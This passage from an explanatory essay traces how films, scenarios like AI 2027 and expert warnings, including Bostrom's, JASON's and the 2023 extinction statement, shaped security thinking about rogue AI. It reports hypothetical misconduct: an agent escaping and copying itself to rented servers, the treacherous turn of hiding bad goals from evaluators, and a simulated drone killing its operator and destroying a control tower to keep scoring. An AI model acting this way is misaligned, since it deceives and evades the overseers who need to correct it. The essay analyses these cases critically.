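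AI 2027 defends its detail by comparing the scenario to military exercises, in which filling in the whole picture exposes problems that people miss when they speak in generalities. Its detail also gave critics more to examine than a film would, including a spreadsheet. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted some of the points. But readers could easily mistake the title for a firm prediction. At publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of the systems it describes was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected them later.

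### Movie plots and probabilities

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, had been arguing against planning from stories since at least 2005. He gave the name "movie-plot threats" to vivid, specific scenarios, such as terrorists with crop dusters or scuba gear, that attract more security effort than their likelihood warrants. A government that guards the subway because it has imagined an attack there wastes its money if the attackers choose a shopping centre. Schneier preferred spending on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which are useful whatever the attackers plan.

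Schneier was therefore unimpressed when governments hired novelists. In *Science Fiction Writers Helping Imagine Future Threats*, he commented on the French programme by recalling what he had written about the American one. He never accepted that 9/11 was a failure of imagination, and blamed it mainly on poor coordination inside the FBI and the attackers' luck. The 9/11 Commission also described many failures of coordination, so the two accounts are closer than their main claims suggest. Both imply that the government already had enough ideas and did too little with them.

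Schneier's objection has a basis in arithmetic. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. The result can never be higher than the probability of the first alone, so each detail that a writer adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, unless the detail was certain anyway. The figures below are invented:

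| Story so far | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent escapes its company's control within five years | – | 20% |
| It copies itself to rented servers | 50% | 10% |
| It steals money to pay for them | 40% | 4% |
| A hostile government finds it and hides it | 10% | 0.4% |
| This happens during a summit | 5% | 0.02% |

By the last row, the story could open a film, and its probability has dropped from one in five to one in 5,000, which lowers its likelihood score from 4 to 1 on the British risk register's scale for accidents.

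People tend to find a scenario more probable when it has more detail, because details make it easier to picture and supply causes for what happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break in relations cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

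The same arithmetic applies when people dismiss a threat by attacking one story about it. Suppose an expert proves that no government would hide an escaped AI. That removes the last two rows of the table, but the chance of an escape is still close to 20%, because the agent could escape in many other ways. Someone who finds *AI 2027* unbelievable therefore has much less reason to doubt that AI could escape control than to doubt that particular story.

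Detailed scenarios help officials plan, because they can't rehearse a response to "something going wrong with AI" without a specific place and time. The same scenarios mislead analysts when they use them to estimate likelihood. Reagan's question about *WarGames* avoided this problem because the Pentagon assessed the general weakness of its computers, not the chance that a teenager would dial into NORAD.

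### Researchers who reject the films as evidence

Some of the people most worried about AI have made similar complaints about fiction. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, described a "good-story bias". He argued that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. Sudden extinction without warning may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. He recommended giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to exciting ones, and thought this might raise our estimate of the total risk as well as redistribute it.

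Bostrom's advice is a reason to doubt some of the scenarios his own readers fear. *AI 2027* has spies, a leaked memo and a dramatic committee vote, so a reader who takes the bias seriously should suspect that it is less likely than it feels. By the same reasoning, that reader should give more credence to passive loss of control, which would make a less marketable film.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, made a broader complaint in a 2007 essay on what he called the logical fallacy of generalisation from fictional evidence. People can learn about the world from real events, but screenwriters invent events to serve a plot, so watching *The Terminator* teaches viewers about screenwriters rather than AI. Yudkowsky noted that people make this mistake even when they argue against a film. If they begin a discussion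 of AI by asking whether machines will really rebel as they do in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, the film has already directed their attention to one possibility, and they never consider thousands of others.

The same warning applies to sceptics. A defence official who says that machines won't turn on us because that only happens in films is also drawing a conclusion from fiction. The defenders of autonomous weapons who brought up *The Terminator* in Geneva made much the same inference. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments show only that the films aren't evidence for either side, so an analyst still needs other evidence to judge whether AI is dangerous.

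### What films have added since 1999

The films have moved on from nuclear command computers. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won. They keep people alive as a source of power and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary life, so hardly anyone knows there is something to resist. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, Samantha, and learns that it is talking to thousands of other people and in love with 641 of them. Samantha and the other systems then leave. They hurt nobody physically, but their users have come to depend on something they can't keep or control.

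Of these films, *Ex Machina* (2014) is the closest to what AI laboratories now worry about. It depicts an evaluation that goes wrong because the system being evaluated understands the evaluator. Nathan, who owns a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Nathan's real test is whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping it escape. Nathan expects an attempt and thinks he has caught it in time, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked inside. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), which President Biden watched at Camp David, the AI deceives whole intelligence agencies.

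Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, gave a useful way to sort such stories in 2019. They studied about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes for intelligent machines, each paired with a fear of what happens when people get what they hoped for or lose control of it. The table adds an example of a film for each pair:

| Hope | Matching fear | Film |
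|---|---|---|
| Immortality, or a much longer life | Inhumanity, losing what makes us human | *Transcendence* (2014) |
| Ease, freedom from work | Obsolescence, when nobody needs people | *WALL-E* (2008) |
| Gratification, pleasure and company from machines | Alienation, preferring machines to people | *Her* |
| Dominance, power over others | Uprising, when the machines take that power | *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* |

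Only uprising corresponds to a rogue AI. Obsolescence and alienation are closer to passive loss of control, the danger Butler and Forster described. Recent films have therefore covered both official categories quite well.

Audiences seem to remember machine uprisings best. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the spread of chatbots and half afterwards. When asked to imagine a very bad future with AI, many students thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third used a film's title as shorthand, and one answered only "Like the Matrix!" When asked to imagine a good future, they became vague and spoke of better healthcare or education. They didn't usually treat the films as predictions, but when asked separately what they expected to happen, they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real.

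These were undergraduates, not intelligence analysts, and three-quarters of them did not like science fiction. But the distinction between what people can imagine and what they expect matters in threat assessment too. An analyst who can easily picture one kind of failure may write that scenario first, even if they know the film behind it is nonsense.

### Experiments on fiction and fear

Interviews can't show whether a film changed anyone's mind, because people who fear machines may choose to watch films about them. In 2018 Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young published a survey experiment designed to avoid part of this problem. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which well-known science fiction films and series they had seen. According to Carpenter and Young's summary for Good Authority, half the sample answered the questions about films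 first, so they were already thinking about killer robots when they gave their opinions. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, which fits Carpenter's earlier survey. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

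This is decent evidence against the claim that campaigners frightened the public with a label, but weaker evidence that films have no effect. Young and Carpenter could not randomise people's past exposure to films, only the order of the questions, and nearly everyone in both halves had presumably seen or heard of *The Terminator*. With about 500 people in each half, a comparison could also easily miss a difference of five percentage points. Carpenter found in earlier work that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect press coverage, so fiction may influence which subjects reporters choose more than what readers think of them.

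Fiction can also reassure people. In an experiment by Appel and colleagues, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. That understanding was linked to more openness towards the robots. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that the effects are complex and depend heavily on context.

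No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a film or story about a rogue AI changes how likely people think one is. The closest large study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used news headlines. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in the three experiments, according to the University of Zurich. The headlines about catastrophe increased fears of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

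So a few short texts can raise fear of the threat they describe, at least for a while. Prior knowledge seems to limit the effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, contains a long invented story about an AI that escapes, despite his warning about fictional evidence. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

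The audience chose to come and there was no control group, so the exact figures are weak evidence about other audiences. The event also mixed argument with storytelling, so newcomers may have been responding to good arguments they hadn't heard before. Still, this pattern is to be expected if vivid material has the most influence on people with few settled views.

*The As-If Machine* (October 2026) describes a study in which participants worked with an AI to build personal scenarios about distant policy risks concerning satellites and science funding. The scenarios made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. Feeling closer to a risk was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites than to science funding, where people's political views already had more influence. The result fits Clarke's experience with Tom Clancy, in that a story can make a danger feel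 real without changing what a person or government does about it.

All these studies tested members of the public or people who had come to hear about AI. Training might make analysts less easily swayed by a good story, though it did not protect the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman tested. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments that place people in controlled versions of a future technology and measure how they respond, though they acknowledge that such simulations have serious validity problems. A simpler experiment would give two groups of analysts the same technical evidence about an AI agent, add a scenario like *AI 2027* for one group, and compare the groups' estimates of the chance that the agent escapes.

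## Warnings about superintelligence reach defence advisers, 2014–2022

Nick Bostrom, who had warned in 2002 against judging dangers by how good a story they make, published his own case for worrying about AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). By superintelligence he meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine that matches people in general ability may soon far surpass them, partly through Good's intelligence explosion.
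2. If one project gets far enough ahead, its machine could become powerful enough to overrule everyone else.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. A superintelligent machine could have almost any final goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible.
4. Whatever its final goal, the machine has reasons to stay switched on, to stop anyone changing that goal, and to acquire resources, because these help with almost anything.
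5. A machine that understood its position would behave well while it was weak and act against its makers only once they couldn't stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, but some steps in the argument are weaker than others. A clever machine could have a bad goal, though how likely that is depends on how its developers train it. The intelligence explosion depends on how fast the machine improves, which Bostrom treated as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Nobody could measure either in 2014. If progress is slow, rivals keep up and people have time to correct their mistakes. Bostrom thought a fast rise likely, but he also wrote that many of the points in his book were probably wrong.

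The treacherous turn is a problem for security analysts because, if a dangerous machine would behave safely while waiting to act, they cannot use test results to tell it from a safe one. Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the danger impossible to disprove. However, machines that try to hide bad goals and fail should appear before machines that succeed, and researchers can look for these early failures.

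Famous people soon took up the warning. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in a newspaper that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be a historic mistake. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book that August and later called AI "our biggest existential threat". In January 2015 both men signed an open letter, much milder than their interviews, that called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial.

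### What the Pentagon asked JASON

JASON, a group of independent scientists, has advised the US government since 1960. In the summer of 2016 its members spent three days hearing talks from defence officials and AI researchers. They published their conclusions in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017).

The Pentagon's research office wanted to build AGI because existing robots coped badly outside narrow, predictable settings. It had not asked JASON for a threat assessment, and three of its four questions were about whether the science was ready. JASON mostly answered that it wasn't. AI was advancing quickly, but only within individual fields, and even self-driving cars could drive on city streets without any element of general intelligence.

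In the introduction, JASON wrote that to "most computer scientists" the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed", a remark that made the news. Its first reason was that the dire predictions concerned AGI, a small research area that got far more attention than its size or success deserved. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large collections of data, had transformed image and speech recognition since about 2010. JASON expected it to affect AGI "only modestly" and saw no sign of a similar revolution in that field.

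JASON cited a 1997 suggestion in The New York Times that a computer champion at the board game Go would show that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with an enormous search through possible moves, but JASON did not consider the win a breakthrough in general intelligence.

The other reason was that people use "autonomy" in two senses. A person is autonomous because they can set their own goals, whereas a weapon is called autonomous because it can follow complicated rules in response to what its sensors detect. JASON gave the example of a South Korean sentry robot that asks strangers for a password and can shoot them if they get it wrong. JASON considered such weapons "not even a small step" towards machines with goals of their own, and thought the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" added to public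 confusion.

JASON was right about the sentry, and its distinction would have improved many of the debates about *The Terminator*. But the distinction doesn't cover machines that get their final goal from people and work out the intermediate goals themselves. Samuel had called these intermediate goals "subsidiary intentions", and Bostrom's argument is about them. The AI agents of 2026 don't need free will to plan long sequences of steps that nobody specified.

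JASON cited no survey of computer scientists, but Katja Grace and colleagues conducted one that same year. The median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. That is low, but higher than one would expect from people who considered the claim uninformed. The researchers agreed with JASON that such machines were a long way off. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who called Musk alarmist, said that most of the 300 experts he had surveyed expected such machines to take at least 50 years.

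JASON also quoted a Stanford panel that had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat. The panel's report looked ahead only to 2030, and Bostrom hadn't said that the danger was imminent. JASON was asking whether anyone was close to building such a machine, rather than Bostrom's question of what would happen if people built one.

Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, presented a remark about 2017 as an assurance about the future. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in its summary that a robot revolt "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", which JASON had not claimed. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Motherboard that he agreed existential threats were unlikely in the near term. In July 2025 the federation and Tegmark's institute held a round table on AI and global risk,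 which they wrote up in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026).

### What JASON left out and what worried it

The briefings JASON received were all unclassified and mostly from academics, and nobody told its members about the Pentagon's own AI development programmes. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and shared many of Bostrom's concerns, spoke to them about the prospects for general intelligence, but JASON did not discuss whether a capable machine with the wrong goal would resist correction.

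JASON came close to the subject of Wiener's 1960 warning, machines that pursue a score, when it described reinforcement learning. In this method, a computer gets a score to maximise and tries out actions until it finds ones that raise it. A program of this kind had learned 43 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and beaten human players at about half of them. JASON valued the method because it doesn't need large sets of labelled examples.

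In its fourth question, about the 2015 open letter, the Pentagon asked JASON whether anyone could verify AI systems, with enough "security and control" to ensure that they do what people want. JASON conceded part of the letter's case by replying that verification was "immature", but did not discuss control separately. At least two of the people who briefed JASON, Russell and Google's Peter Norvig, had signed the letter.

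JASON took the problem of verification seriously and criticised deep learning as weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and accountability. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual inputs, and nobody can check a network's response to every possible input.

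JASON illustrated this with a network that correctly identified a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which tiny change to each pixel would push the picture most directly towards "gibbon", then added the resulting pattern, which looks like random noise, at a strength of 0.007. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the network identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON thought mistakes like this might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons. It recommended that the Pentagon help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, and wanted only a "modest" programme of research on AGI.

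The JASON report that dismissed the threat of rogue AI also identified one of the main obstacles to controlling advanced AI, the difficulty of predicting how a neural network will behave. Although an unreliable network isn't a rogue AI, if engineers can't tell how a network will treat a picture of a panda, they will also struggle to tell whether a more capable system has acquired the wrong goal.

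### How JASON's expectations turned out

| JASON's view in January 2017 | The position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | It is the basis of all the leading general-purpose systems |
| AI advances one field at a time | A single model translates, writes software and interprets pictures |
| With enough data, a network might discuss whether a passer-by in a picture will tip a busker | Models do this routinely |
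| Policy holds back self-driving cars more than technology does | Waymo needed until October 2020 to open a driverless taxi service to the public, in part of Phoenix |
| Cutting-edge research increasingly needs large organisations | A few very rich companies lead the field |
| Nobody can properly verify deep networks | Still true, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered work on standard tests |

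JASON's reason for dismissing the threat was therefore wrong, though it was right about reliability and too optimistic about cars. Its members understood much of what proved them wrong. They knew that networks improved as they and their training data grew, and that doubling both would quadruple training time. In 2016 developers kept training to about two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics chips, which JASON estimated at up to 10²¹ operations. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, or 20,000 times as many. JASON expected manufacturing advances to make each generation of chips only slightly better, and it didn't foresee that companies would buy tens of thousands of them at a time.

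JASON also couldn't have known about the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published five months later. "No present signs" was a fair description of AGI research at the time but a poor forecast, and JASON could have seen why from its own report. There it described how neural networks, long neglected, had produced "unforeseen successes", and warned that nobody can be certain a neglected field won't revive.

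None of this proves Bostrom right. He thought one project might gain a decisive lead, but by 2026 several companies had models of similar ability. Progress had been fast but not sudden.

### Clarke and Eddy's test for an ignored expert

Four months after the JASON report, former White House security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy argued in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) that governments were neglecting several disasters that experts had predicted, including one caused by AI. The title refers to the Trojan princess who foresaw the future but whom nobody believed. Clarke, the counter-terrorism chief who had learned from Tom Clancy's novels, had himself warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001 without getting the response he wanted. He told Big Think that the book covered 14 people, seven who had already proved right and seven whose warnings were still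 unresolved.

Their test sorts the signs of an ignored warning under four headings:

- **The warning.** Nothing like the disaster has happened before, or it sounds outlandish.
- **The decision-makers.** Nobody is clearly responsible for the problem, or those in charge don't understand the technical details.
- **The person giving the warning.** They are a proven expert who argues from data, questions received opinion and feels responsible for acting.
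- **The critics.** They are scientists reluctant to go beyond the evidence, or people with a professional stake in the current view.

Clarke and Eddy's candidate on AI was Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had co-founded an institute whose aim, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. His case easily fits three of the headings. No machine had ever seriously escaped human control, the idea sounded like a film, no department was responsible for it, and many of the critics built AI for a living.

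The heading about the person is harder to apply. Yudkowsky had studied the problem for well over a decade, but he was self-taught and his evidence was mostly argument. According to the Dailymotion description of Clarke's video *How Some People Predict Disasters before They Happen*, Cassandras are always experts "with strong data", and nobody had strong data about superintelligence in 2017. Russell fits better on expertise, but JASON had listened to him for part of a day, so he isn't a very good Cassandra either.

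The claim of neglect was only partly right. In October 2016 a White House technology committee had considered superintelligence and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which Marine Corps University Press published in February 2026, describes an earlier time when few people "even in Silicon Valley" took the security threat of AGI seriously.

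It is unclear whether the test can tell a true warning from a false one. On Perlego, the publisher promises a method to separate accurate Cassandras from "crazy doomsayers". Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), found the authors better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate but wasn't convinced that they had explained how they chose.

Clarke and Eddy's signs are open to doubt because they were derived from seven warnings that came true. Those cases show how often true warnings have the signs, but not how often false ones do, and the chance that a warning with the signs is true depends mainly on the second rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials are ignoring 1,000 expert warnings, of which 20 are true. If 90% of the true warnings and 30% of the false ones have the signs, that makes 18 true warnings and 294 false ones, so a warning with the signs has about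 a 6% chance of being true. If only 1% of the false warnings have them, the chance rises to about 65%.

Many false warnings would probably pass. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He had expertise, data and urgency, and economists dismissed him, but the famines he predicted did not happen. A false warning would also tend to sound outlandish and attract hostile critics.

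The test is more useful for deciding which warnings deserve a second look. A 6% chance of a catastrophe is worth a few analysts' time, and the test may help officials notice that they dismissed a warning for a bad reason, such as never having seen anything like it. They would still have to examine the argument and evidence themselves.

### Two essays from 2017

Writers for a security audience also reached opposite conclusions. On 3 May 2017, Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel studying at the US Army War College, published "A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War" in War Room, the college's online journal (War Room index, 2017). Writing in a personal capacity, he said he thought that superintelligent AI was realistic, that private companies with interests different from the country's would build it without effective limits, and that it threatened human survival. He wanted national strategy to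 treat it as seriously as nuclear deterrence.

Sullivan began with an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes, where participants thought superintelligent AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction this century. People who attend such a conference are more worried than most, so this is weak evidence. He also relied on the growth of computing power, though he admitted that a powerful computer isn't necessarily intelligent. His best argument was that a country loses much less by preparing for a machine that never arrives than by being caught unprepared.

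Sullivan overstated the case against controlling a superintelligence. He called the hope of control a "logical fallacy" because the machine's makers would need to choose a goal that stayed right under all future conditions. But they could use an imperfect goal if the machine let them correct it. Building such a machine may be very hard, but it is not logically impossible. Sullivan also cited *Ex Machina* and the television series *Westworld* to support the danger that a machine might talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky had described this mistake of using fiction as evidence ten years earlier.

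Military planners usually distinguish an enemy's most likely course of action from its most dangerous one, so that they can prepare for the first while keeping the second in mind. Sullivan declared that for superintelligence the two were the same. This made the threat sound urgent, but he didn't judge how likely it was, which is the purpose of an assessment. He correctly predicted that companies, not governments, would lead the field. He also understood that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice, and illustrated this with Musk's joke about a strawberry-picking robot that covers the world in strawberry fields.

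Musk's next warning prompted the other essay, *Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?*, published by The Cipher Brief, a news site for intelligence and security professionals. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that Musk had asked state governors on Saturday 15 July for swift government oversight of AI. The essay dates that speech to "last week", so it was written in the second half of July. It now appears online without a byline, and its author disclaims any expertise in AI and claims to be "more of a national security and intelligence philosopher".

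The essayist considered Musk's case emotional and thought it was persuasive because he was famous. The essayist also thought the danger was so far off that it might never arrive, because people barely understand their own consciousness and so are unlikely to build a self-aware machine. This argument assumes that a dangerous machine must be conscious, but the kind Bostrom described did not have to be, and people had already built a champion Go program without understanding consciousness. The essayist added that nobody can predict the future, which is as much a reason to doubt that the danger is remote as it is to doubt Musk.

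The essay deals more confidently with foreign adversaries. Its author believed that an AI arms race with Russia and China had already begun, and that a treaty would fail because a small team writing code "produces no signature" for inspectors to detect. The author therefore wanted government laboratories and defence companies to work "without interference" while the debate continued. The argument about detection is weaker now, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. JASON had noticed the start of that change six months before the essay.

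Sullivan and the Cipher Brief essayist had seen much the same evidence, and neither claimed to know when superintelligence would arrive. They disagreed mainly about whether a machine could be a threat without malevolent intent. Someone who thinks a threat requires intent will look for a conscious enemy, fail to find one and go back to focusing on Russia and China. Another column in The Cipher Brief set aside self-aware weapons to focus on propaganda. Mugg (2017), in *ASPI suggests*, a round-up from an Australian security institute, compared Musk's argument with Mark Zuckerberg over AI to the plot of a Michael Bay film.

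### IARPA and the National Security Commission

In April 2018, CNAS's *The promise and peril of military applications of artificial intelligence* reported significant growth in discussion of AI and national security, though the public might still picture the Terminator. Jason Matheny, who from 2015 to 2018 directed IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funding body, knew the longer-term worry about superintelligence well. He had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

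*Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, reproduces questions that IARPA put to its programme managers. The managers had to estimate how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn a new technology into a weapon, and to say whether the agency would regret developing it if somebody stole or leaked it. They also had to consider whether foreign intelligence services might misread the project, and whether defences could be developed first.

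These are unusually careful questions for a research agency, but nearly all of them are about adversarial misuse, and none requires a manager to consider whether the technology itself might resist control. Danzig's own concern was broader. He expected the American security establishment to lose control of some of what it built, through accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions between complex systems, and he doubted that keeping a human in the loop would prevent this. He was thinking of pathogens and computer viruses as well as AI, and in his account machines could cause a disaster without having goals of their own.

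Matheny later served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and the vice-chairman was Robert Work, the former defence official who preferred Iron Man to the Terminator. Its final report of March 2021 is more than 700 pages long and mostly about competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI, and wanted much more spending on research, chips and training.

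The commissioners considered several ways people might lose control of military AI. They worried that automated systems on opposing sides could escalate a crisis faster than leaders could follow, and recommended a public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They opposed a treaty ban on autonomous weapons but, like JASON, were concerned about reliability. They wanted more money for testing so that commanders would have good grounds for trusting a system before using it.

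The commissioners wrote almost nothing about AI systems that resist correction. The closest passage is a short one on more general AI, which they thought might bring sudden leaps in ability and new risks. They advised the government to watch for such advances and invest in keeping AI systems aligned with the country's goals and values. They did not estimate how likely a failure was, name an agency to look for one, or list any warning signs. Still, the advice was a change from 2017, when JASON had treated the whole subject as a distraction. According to Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a book Schmidt later wrote with Henry Kissinger and others predicts that states will rush to be first with AGI.

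In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

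## Extinction warnings and the security profession's rebuttals, 2023–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months some of the people building such systems were publicly warning about them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories, in an open letter, to pause their largest experiments. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes.

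On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

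Several of the signatories had worked in security. Martin Hellman co-invented public-key cryptography. Dawn Song is the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore directed a centre on strategic weapons, and Audrey Tang chaired Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security. The press release listed no serving military officers or intelligence officials among its notable signatories.

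The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so an analyst could do very little with it. It also does not mention loss of control, and someone who worried only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could have signed it. A commenter quoted in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum discussion, thought that saying so little was essential to getting such a broad list of signatories. The center wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the danger seriously, and a vague sentence suited that purpose.

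### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, who had spent years arguing against movie-plot threats, also signed the statement. Two days later, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, all of which he thought were worth taking seriously without panic. He thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he concluded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

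His reading was understandable, because few people expect a pandemic or even a nuclear war to kill everyone, but the sentence explicitly mentions extinction.

Schneier had held much the same view since at least 2018, when he wrote in a book that he saw fear of AI more as a mirror of society than as a sign of the future. He argued that most of the risks of robot soldiers already exist in autonomous weapons. He did worry about catastrophes from adversarial misuse of machines that act on the physical world, because one flaw can let an attacker into every copy of a product. He also quoted the researchers Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance. He agreed with them, and with their conclusion that, if so, more urgent risks deserved more weight.

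He expected to see any new danger coming. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before truly dangerous ones, and merely annoying machines before those. This is a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI would appear without warning, but a weaker reason to feel safe, since warnings help only if somebody is looking for them and can act before the next generation of machines arrives. The argument also assumes that more capable machines will not be better at hiding what they are doing, which Bostrom's treacherous turn gives us reason to doubt.

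### The drone that killed its operator

A week before the extinction statement, on 23 and 24 May, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on air combat. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on a system that stops F-16s from flying into the ground, which pilots had resisted because it took over the controls. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) described his talk near the end of the society's very long article on the conference, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under a heading about whether Skynet was already here.

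By their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and learned that the operator sometimes kept it from earning them, so it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to call off its attacks.

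The story spread around the beginning of June. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported it as a real test. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* at first did the same, comparing the test with *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, and then added corrections as they came in. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, said that the service had not run any such simulation and suggested that people had taken the colonel's comments out of context. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said that he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never tested armed AI in this way. He added that it didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

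The Guardian's 3 June report, reproduced in part in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), traced the confusion to the society's article. That seems generous to Hamilton, because Robinson and Bridgewater quote him as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to take out of context. The War Zone questioned whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton would have known, and no evidence of a test has emerged. Gizmodo raised the possibility of a cover-up but admitted there was no real reason to believe it.

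Another American officer at the conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, presented a series of short stories about future wars that he had written to make commanders think about new technology. Hamilton would not have needed to correct his drone story if he had also introduced it as fiction.

### Why the points go wrong

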